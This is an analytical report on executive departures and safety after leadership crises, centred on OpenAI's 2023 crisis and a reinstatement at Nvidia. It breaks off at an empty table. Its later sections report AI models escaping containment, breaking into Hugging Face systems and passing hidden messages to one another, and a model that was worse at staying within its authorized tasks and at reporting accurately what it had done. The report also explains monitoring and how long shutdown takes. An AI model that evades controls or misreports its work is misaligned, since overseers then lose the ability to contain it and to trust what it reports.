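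Sutskever's exit is the easiest to connect to the crisis, since he voted to remove Altman and left the board when Altman returned. Karpathy said that no particular event or drama had led to his own exit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that Murati told a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly to restore order. But she had also testified to concerns about Altman's leadership, and Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realizing that she was the wind. Neither "ally" nor "opponent" describes Murati well, since she helped to bring Altman back and left ten months later.

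The reasons people give for leaving are weak evidence of why they left, because those who own shares in the company, or may want to work with it again, have an incentive to be polite. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticize the company.

### The departures of summer 2026

OpenAI lost another group of senior people nearly three years after the crisis. The changes began in April, when Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects and two other executives took leave for health reasons, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). One of them, Fidji Simo, who ran much of the business under Altman, stepped down in July but remained an adviser.

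Lightcap announced his exit on 11 August. Two days later Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced hers. OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, who had been president of the security company Wiz. The Financial Times reported that week that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left without a public announcement. The head of safety systems and the chief futurist had also left.

The 2023 crisis is a poor explanation for most of these exits, because people who joined OpenAI later can't have left over the side they took in it. OpenAI had hired Dresser only in December 2025, according to Capital's *Plecări în lanț de la Open AI înainte de listarea la bursă*, and Bakalar stayed less than a year. Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* that nearly all the senior women OpenAI had recruited as it built up its business had left within about two years.

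Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the exits an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Brockman publicly described them as a change of focus before the company's planned IPO. He had lost his post as chair in 2023 and was now rebuilding the leadership team. The reinstatement may therefore have influenced these departures indirectly, by determining who would choose OpenAI's executives in 2026.

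### Why so few threats become resignations

More than 700 of about 770 OpenAI employees threatened to resign in November 2023 unless the board brought Altman back. The board reinstated him, so they had no reason to leave. The three senior researchers who had resigned on the first night also returned, and one of them, Jakub Pachocki, became chief scientist when Sutskever left.

The number of exits a forecaster should expect in the following month is

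signatories × (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the chance of reinstatement, a is the share who would leave if the founder returned, and b is the share who would leave if he didn't. Suppose that a is 2%, b is 50% and p is 50%. The forecast for 700 signatories is then 182 exits. Once reinstatement is certain it drops to 14, though nobody's loyalty has changed.

A mass threat to resign predicts reinstatement better than it predicts attrition, because the directors have to respond before they can see whether half the staff will really go. Signing the letter is also a collective promise made in a crisis, whereas people usually resign one at a time, for a particular job or after a particular disappointment. Murati and Sutskever both signed the OpenAI letter, and both left within a year.

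No published count shows how many signatories have left since, and even a large number would need to be compared with ordinary turnover. At an assumed turnover rate of 15% a year, about 270 of the 700 (39%) would have left after three years even if the crisis had no lasting effect. Similarly, a forecast of how many of the Nvidia employees who signed the petition for Huang will leave now that he is back should start from Nvidia's usual attrition.

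### Departures without a crisis

Share sales can lead many employees to leave even without a leadership dispute. OpenAI's shares were hard to sell while the company was private, so employees depended on occasional sales that it arranged. Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some who weren't leaders, had made about $10 million from recent buyouts. Someone with that much money can afford to start a company or stop working. Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, because they lose those shares if they leave. A forecaster should expect exits to cluster after share sales and vesting dates, so a cluster that follows a leadership dispute is weak evidence that the dispute caused it.

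OpenAI's value also rose from about $86 billion in the share sale planned for late 2023 to $852 billion by August 2026. If the reinstatement helped protect that value, it also gave many employees enough money to leave.

Rival offers have a similar effect. In summer 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, and Altman said Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Investors were also willing to put billions of dollars into new labs run by former OpenAI leaders, including Sutskever's and Murati's. Few of the managers in Hayes and colleagues' data from the 1990s could have expected anything comparable, so the 13.8% in that data is probably too low a normal departure rate for an AI lab.

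An approaching IPO can also drive researchers away. In Business Insider's *Why Growing Companies Often See Their Most Innovative Employees Bolt*, the economist Shai Bernstein links inventors' departures to companies changing their projects to please investors. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) reports that the company was also fighting a perception that it had lost ground to Anthropic, which would worry people whose wealth was mostly in its shares.

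Co-founders allow a rough comparison between labs because outsiders can track all of them. Three of the five co-founders who worked at OpenAI alongside Altman left within a year of the crisis, which is an unusual number by the standards of listed companies. If each had a 13.8% chance of leaving, three or more would leave only about 2% of the time. At 24.4%, the rate under a newcomer CEO, that would happen about 10% of the time.

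It is less clear whether OpenAI's departure rate was high for an AI lab. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 other co-founders, and at least six of them (55%) had left by February 2026, although nobody had removed Musk. That share is close to OpenAI's 60%, but the departures were spread over more than two years. At Anthropic, all seven co-founders still jointly held the company's controlling share when it filed for its IPO in October 2026. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, stepped down in the same week that Lightcap announced his exit.

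The labs differ so much and the groups are so small that we can't tell whether the crisis caused most of the co-founders' departures from OpenAI or almost none of them. Most plausibly, it made some of them leave sooner. Sutskever would probably have stayed longer if he had never voted against Altman, while Karpathy and Schulman had attractive alternatives anyway. After the next reinstatement at an AI lab, a forecaster should start from that lab's own recent attrition and assign most of the extra risk of departure to the few people who openly backed the removal, especially in the first year.

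## How strategy and safety policy change with the chief executive

The best evidence on start-ups indicates that they become less likely to make a major change after losing a founder. Yet investors who fire a founder usually want the company to grow in a different direction, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves*. They tend to assume that the founder is attached to the original plan and that a successor will drop it more easily. Established companies do tend to change strategy under a new chief executive, especially one hired from outside.

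### Start-ups that lose a founder

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, tested two opposing views of how founders affect change. Founders may hold it back because they see the company's business too narrowly or are committed to the way it already works, or they may be best able to bring together the resources it needs.

Kim and Kim used US administrative records on 33,000 start-ups from 1990 to 2015, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. They counted a company as having changed if it switched industry or relocated, which suggests a new focus or new customers.

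Start-ups generally became less likely to change after a founder left. To avoid selection effects, Kim and Kim also compared start-ups where a founder had died prematurely with similar start-ups in the same region and industry that had not lost anyone. The companies that lost a founder were again less likely to change.

Rice Business reports that losing a founder makes a start-up about 24% less likely to switch industry or move, while Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed one of the researchers, puts the reduction at about 50%. Recessions may explain the difference, because Rice Business also reports that the risk of stagnation almost doubles if the founder is lost during a downturn, and twice 24% is 48%. For ordinary times, 24% is the safer figure. Most start-ups don't switch industry or move, whoever runs them, and the 24% is a relative reduction. If 10 in 100 start-ups would otherwise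 have made one of these changes, about 7.6 would do so after losing a founder.

Kim and Kim attribute the drop in change after a company loses its founder to the founder's authority to move people from their current work to something new. Rice Business gives the example of J. Willard Marriott, who turned a root beer stand into a restaurant chain and then a hotel company. But founders can also use their authority to block change. Tim Westergren, a co-founder of the internet radio company Pandora, refused for years to let listeners choose individual songs, even as Spotify grew by offering that. The drop in change was smaller when the lost founder had more experience in the same industry, which suggests that such founders had been preventing change at some companies.

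The 24% is probably too high for an ouster when the board has already hired a successor to carry out a particular plan, though it may be about right for a sudden ouster with no successor chosen. Closures could also account for some of the effect. Choi and colleagues found that start-ups often close after such a death, and a closed company can't switch industry.

### Established companies

*CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis that combines results from earlier studies, covering 13,578 changes of chief executive in 60 samples from 1972 to 2013. Companies changed strategy more after a new chief executive arrived, and their performance suffered in the short term.

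Outsider CEOs made more strategic changes than insider CEOs. Long-run performance improved under insiders, while the extra changes made by outsiders lowered it. Earlier, Huson and colleagues found larger improvements under outsiders at listed companies, so the effect on profits is less settled than the effect on strategy.

Schepker and colleagues found that whether a succession was forced or planned made no difference to later strategic change. A forecaster trying to predict a sharp change in strategy can therefore learn more from where the successor comes from than from the fact that the board fired the previous CEO.

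A forced exit can matter in some cases even if it makes no difference on average. Zhang, Bhabra and colleagues measured how much new chief executives differed from their predecessors. When there was a mandate for change, very different successors were more likely to cut staff, sell off businesses and run a company whose strategy kept changing. A large difference hurt performance after a disruptive succession, but helped when nobody had forced the predecessor out and the company had been doing well.

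Chief executives promoted from within also differ in how much they change strategy. *Why do some insider CEOs make more strategic changes than others* (Zhu, 2020) found that those with a lot of experience on other companies' boards and very little on their own company's board made the most strategic changes. A long-serving deputy with that background could change more than the label "insider" suggests.

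Selection probably explains some of the contrast with start-ups. The board of a large company may decide on a new strategy first and then hire a chief executive to carry it out. The same board might have pushed that strategy through under the old chief executive. Nobody chose the deaths that Kim and Kim studied, so they were not part of a planned change in strategy.

### Who controls what a change needs

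The rest of the contrast probably comes from who controls the company's resources. In a young company, investors may have backed the founder personally, and staff may have joined because of the founder. A successor has to win these people over before asking them to do something new. At an established company, most of this control comes with the job. A new chief executive takes over a budget, a management team and a planning process that worked before their predecessor arrived.

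Company age is only a rough guide to which situation applies. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* reports that founders' deaths raise staff turnover more at older and larger start-ups, so a founder's hold on employees doesn't reliably fade as a company grows. A better guide is a list of what a particular change would require and who controls each item. An AI lab's new chief executive might inherit signed contracts for computing power but find that the senior researchers answer only to the founder. The new chief executive could then easily change the lab's prices or products but struggle to change its research.

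### Founders and environmental violations

Strategy research doesn't show whether a change makes a company safer, because closing a dangerous plant and cutting the maintenance budget both count as strategic change. Studies of safety and compliance outside AI are more relevant, although most compare different companies instead of following one company before and after its chief executive is removed.

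*Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations* (Abebe and Acharya, 2022) examined major environmental violations at S&P 1500 companies between 2009 and 2018. Founder-led companies were less likely to commit a violation and committed fewer of them. Abebe and Acharya expected this because founders feel attached to their companies and see themselves as stewards. But among older companies, those led by founders had more violations.

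We can't conclude that removing a founder increases violations at a young company and reduces them at an old one. Few founders still run their companies after several decades, and those who do may have lasted because nobody could challenge them. That lack of challenge could be causing the violations, and it might continue after the founder leaves if the same directors stay.

A study of medical devices gives a reason to doubt the stewardship argument. Companies whose chief executives owned more stock appeared to leave dangerous devices on the market for longer (Gies College of Business, 2023), and founders usually own more stock than hired managers. This finding is compatible with the stewardship argument if strong attachment to a company makes a chief executive more eager to prevent harm but also slower to admit it. US regulators rely on device makers to start recalls themselves, so a reluctant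 chief executive can easily delay them.

A more capable successor isn't necessarily safer. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Potsdam, Kutter used enforcement actions by more than 50 US federal agencies to test how much misconduct depends on who is chief executive. The chief executive affected how likely, frequent and severe offences were, and the effect was stronger for labour and environmental offences than for financial ones. More able chief executives were associated with more non-financial misconduct, perhaps because they pushed harder for results.

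### Recalls after a new chief executive arrives

The clearest evidence on what follows a change of chief executive comes from product recalls. *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry* (Mayo, Ball and Mills, 2022) covers 125 listed companies that appointed 307 new chief executives and announced 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were most likely just after an appointment and became much rarer until the next one. The rate was 77% higher in roughly the first three years than later, according to Indiana University's *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021).

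Products probably don't become more dangerous the moment someone new takes over. Mayo and colleagues argue that new chief executives can blame the previous one for a defect, while those who have been in the job for years would have to take the blame themselves. The number of recalls depends on two things:

recalls = dangerous defects × share of them that the company announces

Suppose a company has ten dangerous defects. If a long-serving chief executive would announce recalls for 30% of them and a successor would announce recalls for 53% of the same ten, the change in leadership raises the number of recalls from 3 to 5.3, an increase of 77%. (The defects and percentages are invented.) Customers are better protected under the successor, even though the higher recall count makes the company look less safe.

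Two other findings support this explanation. The early rise in recalls was larger when the previous chief executive had left under pressure, which makes that person easier to blame. This could also be because a board may dismiss a chief executive over bad products, which the successor then has to recall. The later fall was steeper for recalls that companies had more freedom to avoid, which is harder to explain unless some companies held back recalls.

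Recalls can also cause chief executives to leave. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* reports that companies are more likely to replace their chief executive after a recall, especially one that was proactive and offered customers generous remedies. This gives chief executives who want to keep their jobs a reason to delay recalls. It also makes comparisons of safety before and after a dismissal prone to regression to the mean.

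### Injuries at work

Chief executives affect workplace injuries mainly through senior managers and supervisors. A Canadian study described in OHS Insider's *Study Shows CEOs Indirectly Influence Safety Culture & Worker Injuries* surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline workers at 54 organizations. One of the researchers explains in EHS Journal's *New Research* that when the chief executive pays for maintenance and training and gives safety staff authority, senior managers treat safety as a priority, supervisors copy them, and fewer workers get hurt.

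A change of chief executive should take time to affect injuries, and it may have little effect if the managers below stay and carry on as before. If those managers leave with the founder, the new chief executive's choice of replacements will matter more at first than his or her own attitude to safety.

Boards that want to restrain a chief executive often appoint someone else as chair, but this may not make workers safer. Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* reports that a Finnish team found fewer injuries and illnesses at organizations whose chief executive had a larger role, such as also chairing the board. The comparison can't show that combining the jobs prevents injuries, because directors may be more willing to let one person do both at a well-run company.

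*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* reports that injury rates fell substantially and stayed lower after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies. But a buyout changes the owners and often the way the company operates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the chief executive.

None of this research tracks violations and injuries after companies force out a founder-CEO and compares them with those at companies that had equally bad safety records but kept their founder-CEO. That would be the most useful study for forecasting the effects of an ouster. Without it, a forecaster has no measured base rate for whether safety gets better or worse after a founder's removal, and should start close to even odds.

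### Nvidia's new compliance structures

Nvidia shows that a company can quickly build new structures around a chief executive, though they reveal little at first. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang* that on 10 November, with Huang still chief executive, the board had neither a chair nor a head of compliance. By the end of the month, it had a chair, a new committee and plans for a chief compliance officer.

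Nvidia's independent directors first hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm to run the investigation. On 17 November, while Huang was out, the board created a committee on national security and export controls. The company's security and trade compliance teams report directly to the three-member committee, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). The immediate concern was Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that is suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Its former head was the woman at the centre of the scandal.

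Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*, reports that the trade compliance team already existed and that the board changed whom the team reports to. This change could matter a great deal if a sales manager and a compliance manager disagree, but it doesn't by itself add any staff or checks.

The plan for the compliance officer changed within a week. In the reinstatement announcement, Nvidia said the officer would report to the board's nominations and governance committee. On 30 November, news emerged that the officer would report directly to Huang (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Plans New Compliance Role as Lawmakers Scrutinize China Business* (2026) describes the officer as reporting to both Huang and the board.

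The officer's reporting line matters most when Huang wants a sale that the officer thinks is illegal. An officer who can report directly to the directors can take the dispute to them, while one who reports only to Huang would have to bypass the person who may control their pay and job. Reporting to the chief executive also has advantages, because other managers are more likely to consult someone who sees Huang every week.

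| New structure | What would show that conduct had changed |
|---|---|
| Independent investigation | The board publishes the findings and acts on any that are unfavourable to Huang |
| Committee on national security and export controls | The committee stops a large sale or drops a customer because of the risk of diversion |
| Chief compliance officer | The officer overrules sales staff, and the directors back the officer in a dispute with Huang |

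None of this had visibly happened by early December. Inside the Suits' *Cooperating with the committee investigating him* (2026) describes the investigation as still unfinished. Outsiders may never hear about a sale that the committee stops, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that nothing has changed. The number of smuggling cases is also a poor measure, because it could fall if Nvidia has become more careful or if smugglers have got better at hiding.

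Research on boards gives only modest reason to expect much from the new committees. Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022), in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, studied 2,844 listed US companies from 2007 to 2019. Companies with diverse boards of a suitable size and well-functioning audit committees had fewer violations, but director independence did not show the same benefit. Nvidia emphasized in its announcement that both new committees consist solely of independent directors, but how well the committees work will probably matter more.

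The odds formula shows why new structures should move a forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance (odds of 0.67) that Nvidia's handling of risky sales will really improve. Companies under this much political pressure create committees whether or not they mean to change. If 90% of companies that go on to improve create one, and 70% of those that don't improve also do, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.3, and the probability rises to about 46%. Now suppose that 20% of companies that improve move the compliance officer's reporting line towards the chief executive, compared with 40% of those that don't. That ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability from 46% to 30%. These percentages are illustrative, and the second ratio should be closer to 1 if the officer keeps a real reporting line to the board. An action that costs the company money, such as refusing a large order, should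 have a much higher ratio than either announcement, because a company that only wanted to look careful would be far less likely to take it.

### What could carry over to an AI lab

The recall research is the most applicable to AI labs, because they also decide much of what they disclose. After an ouster, a permanent successor can blame the founder for earlier problems and so has a reason to reveal them. A burst of incident reports in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that the lab had become less safe, and might be a good sign. A founder who returns within days has no predecessor to blame, so forecasters shouldn't expect the same burst. The 77% figure comes from consumer products, and forecasters shouldn't apply it to AI labs.

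The evidence on injuries suggests watching the managers between the chief executive and the technical work. If the heads of the safety teams keep their jobs, budgets and power to delay a release, safety practice will probably change slowly, whatever the new chief executive says. This is less likely at a small lab, where the chief executive may personally decide when a model is ready.

Kim and Kim's result applies to only some safety decisions. Rewriting a published policy takes little coordination, so a new chief executive could do it in the first week. Moving researchers and computing power from products to safety work takes far more, and losing the founder could make it harder even if the successor wants it. After a removal, a lab's published policies may therefore change well before its spending does. An outside successor makes a change in either more likely, but research on succession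 doesn't show whether the change will favour safety.

The results from Abebe and Acharya, Kutter, and Eugster and colleagues depend on regulators that define, look for and record violations in the same way at hundreds of companies. They are a reasonable guide to Nvidia's compliance with export law, which government agencies enforce. AI labs' model testing has no comparable record of violations to forecast, and there are only a few leading labs to compare, so the results are a poor guide to how carefully a lab tests its models. The threat of a penalty may also partly explain why the companies in those studies behaved well.

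If regulators required AI labs to report the date they learned of each serious flaw in their models, forecasters could see whether a new or returning chief executive shortened the delay in acting on them. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires companies that recall a product to report the date they learned of the defect, and the average delay for medical products is about 90 days.

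## Safety at OpenAI and other AI labs after leadership changes

OpenAI is the only leading AI lab whose board has removed a founder-CEO and then taken him back, so its record since November 2023 is the closest precedent for another such case. The record is mixed. OpenAI disbanded its best-known safety team within six months of Sam Altman's return. In 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, but that year it also paused training twice and cancelled the release of a model. The 2023 crisis probably explains only part of this record, because labs without such a crisis also loosened their safety commitments.

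### What outsiders can measure

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists features that AI labs' safety policies share, such as conditions for halting development, the timing of tests, internal and external oversight, and procedures for changing the policy. These features describe what a lab intends to do, so forecasters also need measures of what it actually does.

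| Measure | What to compare before and after | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | Successive versions of the safety policy | A lab may ignore a strict policy, or drop a promise it was never going to keep |
| Computing power and staff | The share of computing power for safety work; who runs the safety teams | Labs seldom publish figures, and a reorganization can move people without changing their work |
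| Testing before release | Time allowed, outside testers, and whether results appear by the release date | A long report can describe shallow tests |
| Delayed or cancelled releases | Models held back, and the reasons | More delays may mean worse models |
| Treatment of dissenting staff | Dismissals, exit terms and ways to raise concerns | Confidentiality hides the evidence on both sides |
| Outside ratings | Grades from the same rater under the same criteria | Raters rely heavily on what labs choose to publish |

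Delayed releases are the easiest to misread because, like product recalls, they depend both on how often something goes wrong and on how often the company acts on it. Suppose one model fails the lab's safety standard in the first year and the lab holds it back. The next year, four fail and the lab holds back three. Delays have tripled, but the lab has become less strict, since it now lets a quarter of the failing models through.

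### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

That promise was smaller than it sounds because it referred to a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and doubled its supply every year, the team's 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year and just over 1% after four.

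Even so, OpenAI doesn't seem to have given the team the share of computing power it promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures showing how much the team received. It presented the breakup as a way of building safety work into research more widely and put John Schulman in charge of that work, but he left for Anthropic three months later.

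The end of the superalignment team is the strongest evidence that the crisis damaged safety work, since Sutskever had been on the losing side of the crisis. But Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities for quite some time, so the conflict may have started earlier. OpenAI had also lost safety researchers before anyone tried to remove Altman. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and 2021 and founded Anthropic.

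Other changes in 2024 were also mixed for safety. In May, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it in September, when OpenAI said the committee could delay a release. But in October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI.

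OpenAI's main written commitment on safety is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. OpenAI published the framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. The crisis can't have prompted the decision to write it, because OpenAI (2023) had already described it as under development in October, ahead of a British government summit on AI safety.

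The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document" in an update on its voluntary commitments, and published a second version two months later. Under the second version, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have such safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are needed, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and the board's committee oversees their decisions.

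It isn't obvious which version is stricter, because OpenAI graded the risk left after safeguards under the first and grades what a model can do under the second. But the second dropped persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would have to announce this and stay more protective than the rival.

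Testing seems to have become more rushed over the same period. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that internal and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, down from months. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

### The breach of July 2026 and the two pauses

The largest changes in OpenAI's safety practice followed a breach in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the agents got online through an internal service for downloading software components, which was connected to the internet. They also left files on the service as messages to one another, although OpenAI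 had meant to keep them isolated.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model chiefly involved in the Hugging Face breach. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated the model's capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Critics can fairly see this as the kind of failure a well-resourced safety team exists to prevent, though nobody can know whether the superalignment team would have prevented it.

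On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and Constantin notes that most of the existing version dated from December 2023. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

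New monitoring of OpenAI's most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. If the 20% comes on top of normal use, monitoring takes 20 of every 120 units, or about 17% of the total, rather than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin describes. The monitoring is better evidence of a real commitment than the 2023 promise, because OpenAI made the added computing power compulsory and tied it to particular training runs. Unlike that promise, it covers watching today's models rather than research into controlling future ones.

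The second pause followed a failure of the new safeguards. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model.

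Giving up a training run is a bigger sacrifice than writing a new policy document, so it is stronger evidence of caution. But OpenAI may have had little choice, because a Senate committee was already investigating the July breach, and another escape with no visible response would have badly hurt the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the November paper

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized tasks and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI had been expected to add it to ChatGPT in October (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

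This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a release for safety reasons since Altman's return. The company had trained a model less trustworthy than the one it was meant to replace. Customers didn't wait long, since OpenAI released a successor in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are.

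On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, it also published a paper on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Regulators expect such arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", a weaker commitment than the paper's opening argument suggests.

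OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the fullest account of its practices. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Once employees use a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release.

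The most precise claim concerns shutdown. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But the shutdown is only the last part of the delay:

time to stop = detection + decision + shutdown

In September these took up to 15 minutes, 3 minutes and 150 minutes, for a total of up to 168 minutes. If detection and the first human response took as long as they did then, and that person gave the order immediately, the new system would cut the total to under 19 minutes. A working automatic halt would save a few more minutes. Detection would account for nearly all of the remaining time, so the detection time is the next figure to ask OpenAI for.

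Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose making an incident public, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Disclosure was slower before this policy. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June and that the authorities heard about it only in September. On the day the paper came out, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. Better monitoring may account for some of these incidents being found, so the total can't show whether OpenAI became less careful.

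OpenAI's own account of 2026 is that it slows down when the evidence requires it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Lehane also called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. This was a change of position, since OpenAI had opposed a major Californian safety bill in 2024. Lehane attributed the change to a jump in what models could do.

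### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI's treatment of safety staff in 2026 is harder to reconcile with that account. At the start of October, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

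ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information the researchers had shared.

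Both accounts could be largely true. An employee may break an information rule for safety's sake, and a company may enforce that rule most strictly when the information embarrasses it. OpenAI could support its version by showing that it dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches, or by letting an independent person review the evidence confidentially. The researchers' version would be more credible if METR or other outside evaluators lost access.

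OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for feedback and that his earlier warning to the board about weak security had counted against him. Two similar disputes in under three years make it less likely that either was only about confidentiality. But safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they would be overrepresented among people accused of leaking even if OpenAI applied its rules evenly.

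The effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the loss of three researchers. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted the dismissals with Altman's calls to slow development. If staff do become less willing to speak up, outsiders will hear fewer complaints and could easily mistake this for an improvement.

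David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs need the rigour of nuclear plants. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes no reported link between his exit and the dismissals.

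Robinson mainly criticizes "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as systems become more capable. His argument deserves weight because he saw the evidence behind a dozen launches. But we can infer little from it about the effect of the 2023 crisis, because OpenAI was already working this way when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Robinson stayed for almost three years of his three and a half years there after Altman's return.

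### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

To estimate what the crisis changed, a forecaster can compare OpenAI with labs that had the same technology and the same rivals but no crisis:

effect of the crisis = change at OpenAI − change at comparable labs

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best labs to compare with OpenAI. Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until he stepped down in August 2026, so that comparison ends there. The grades in the table come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI.

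| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
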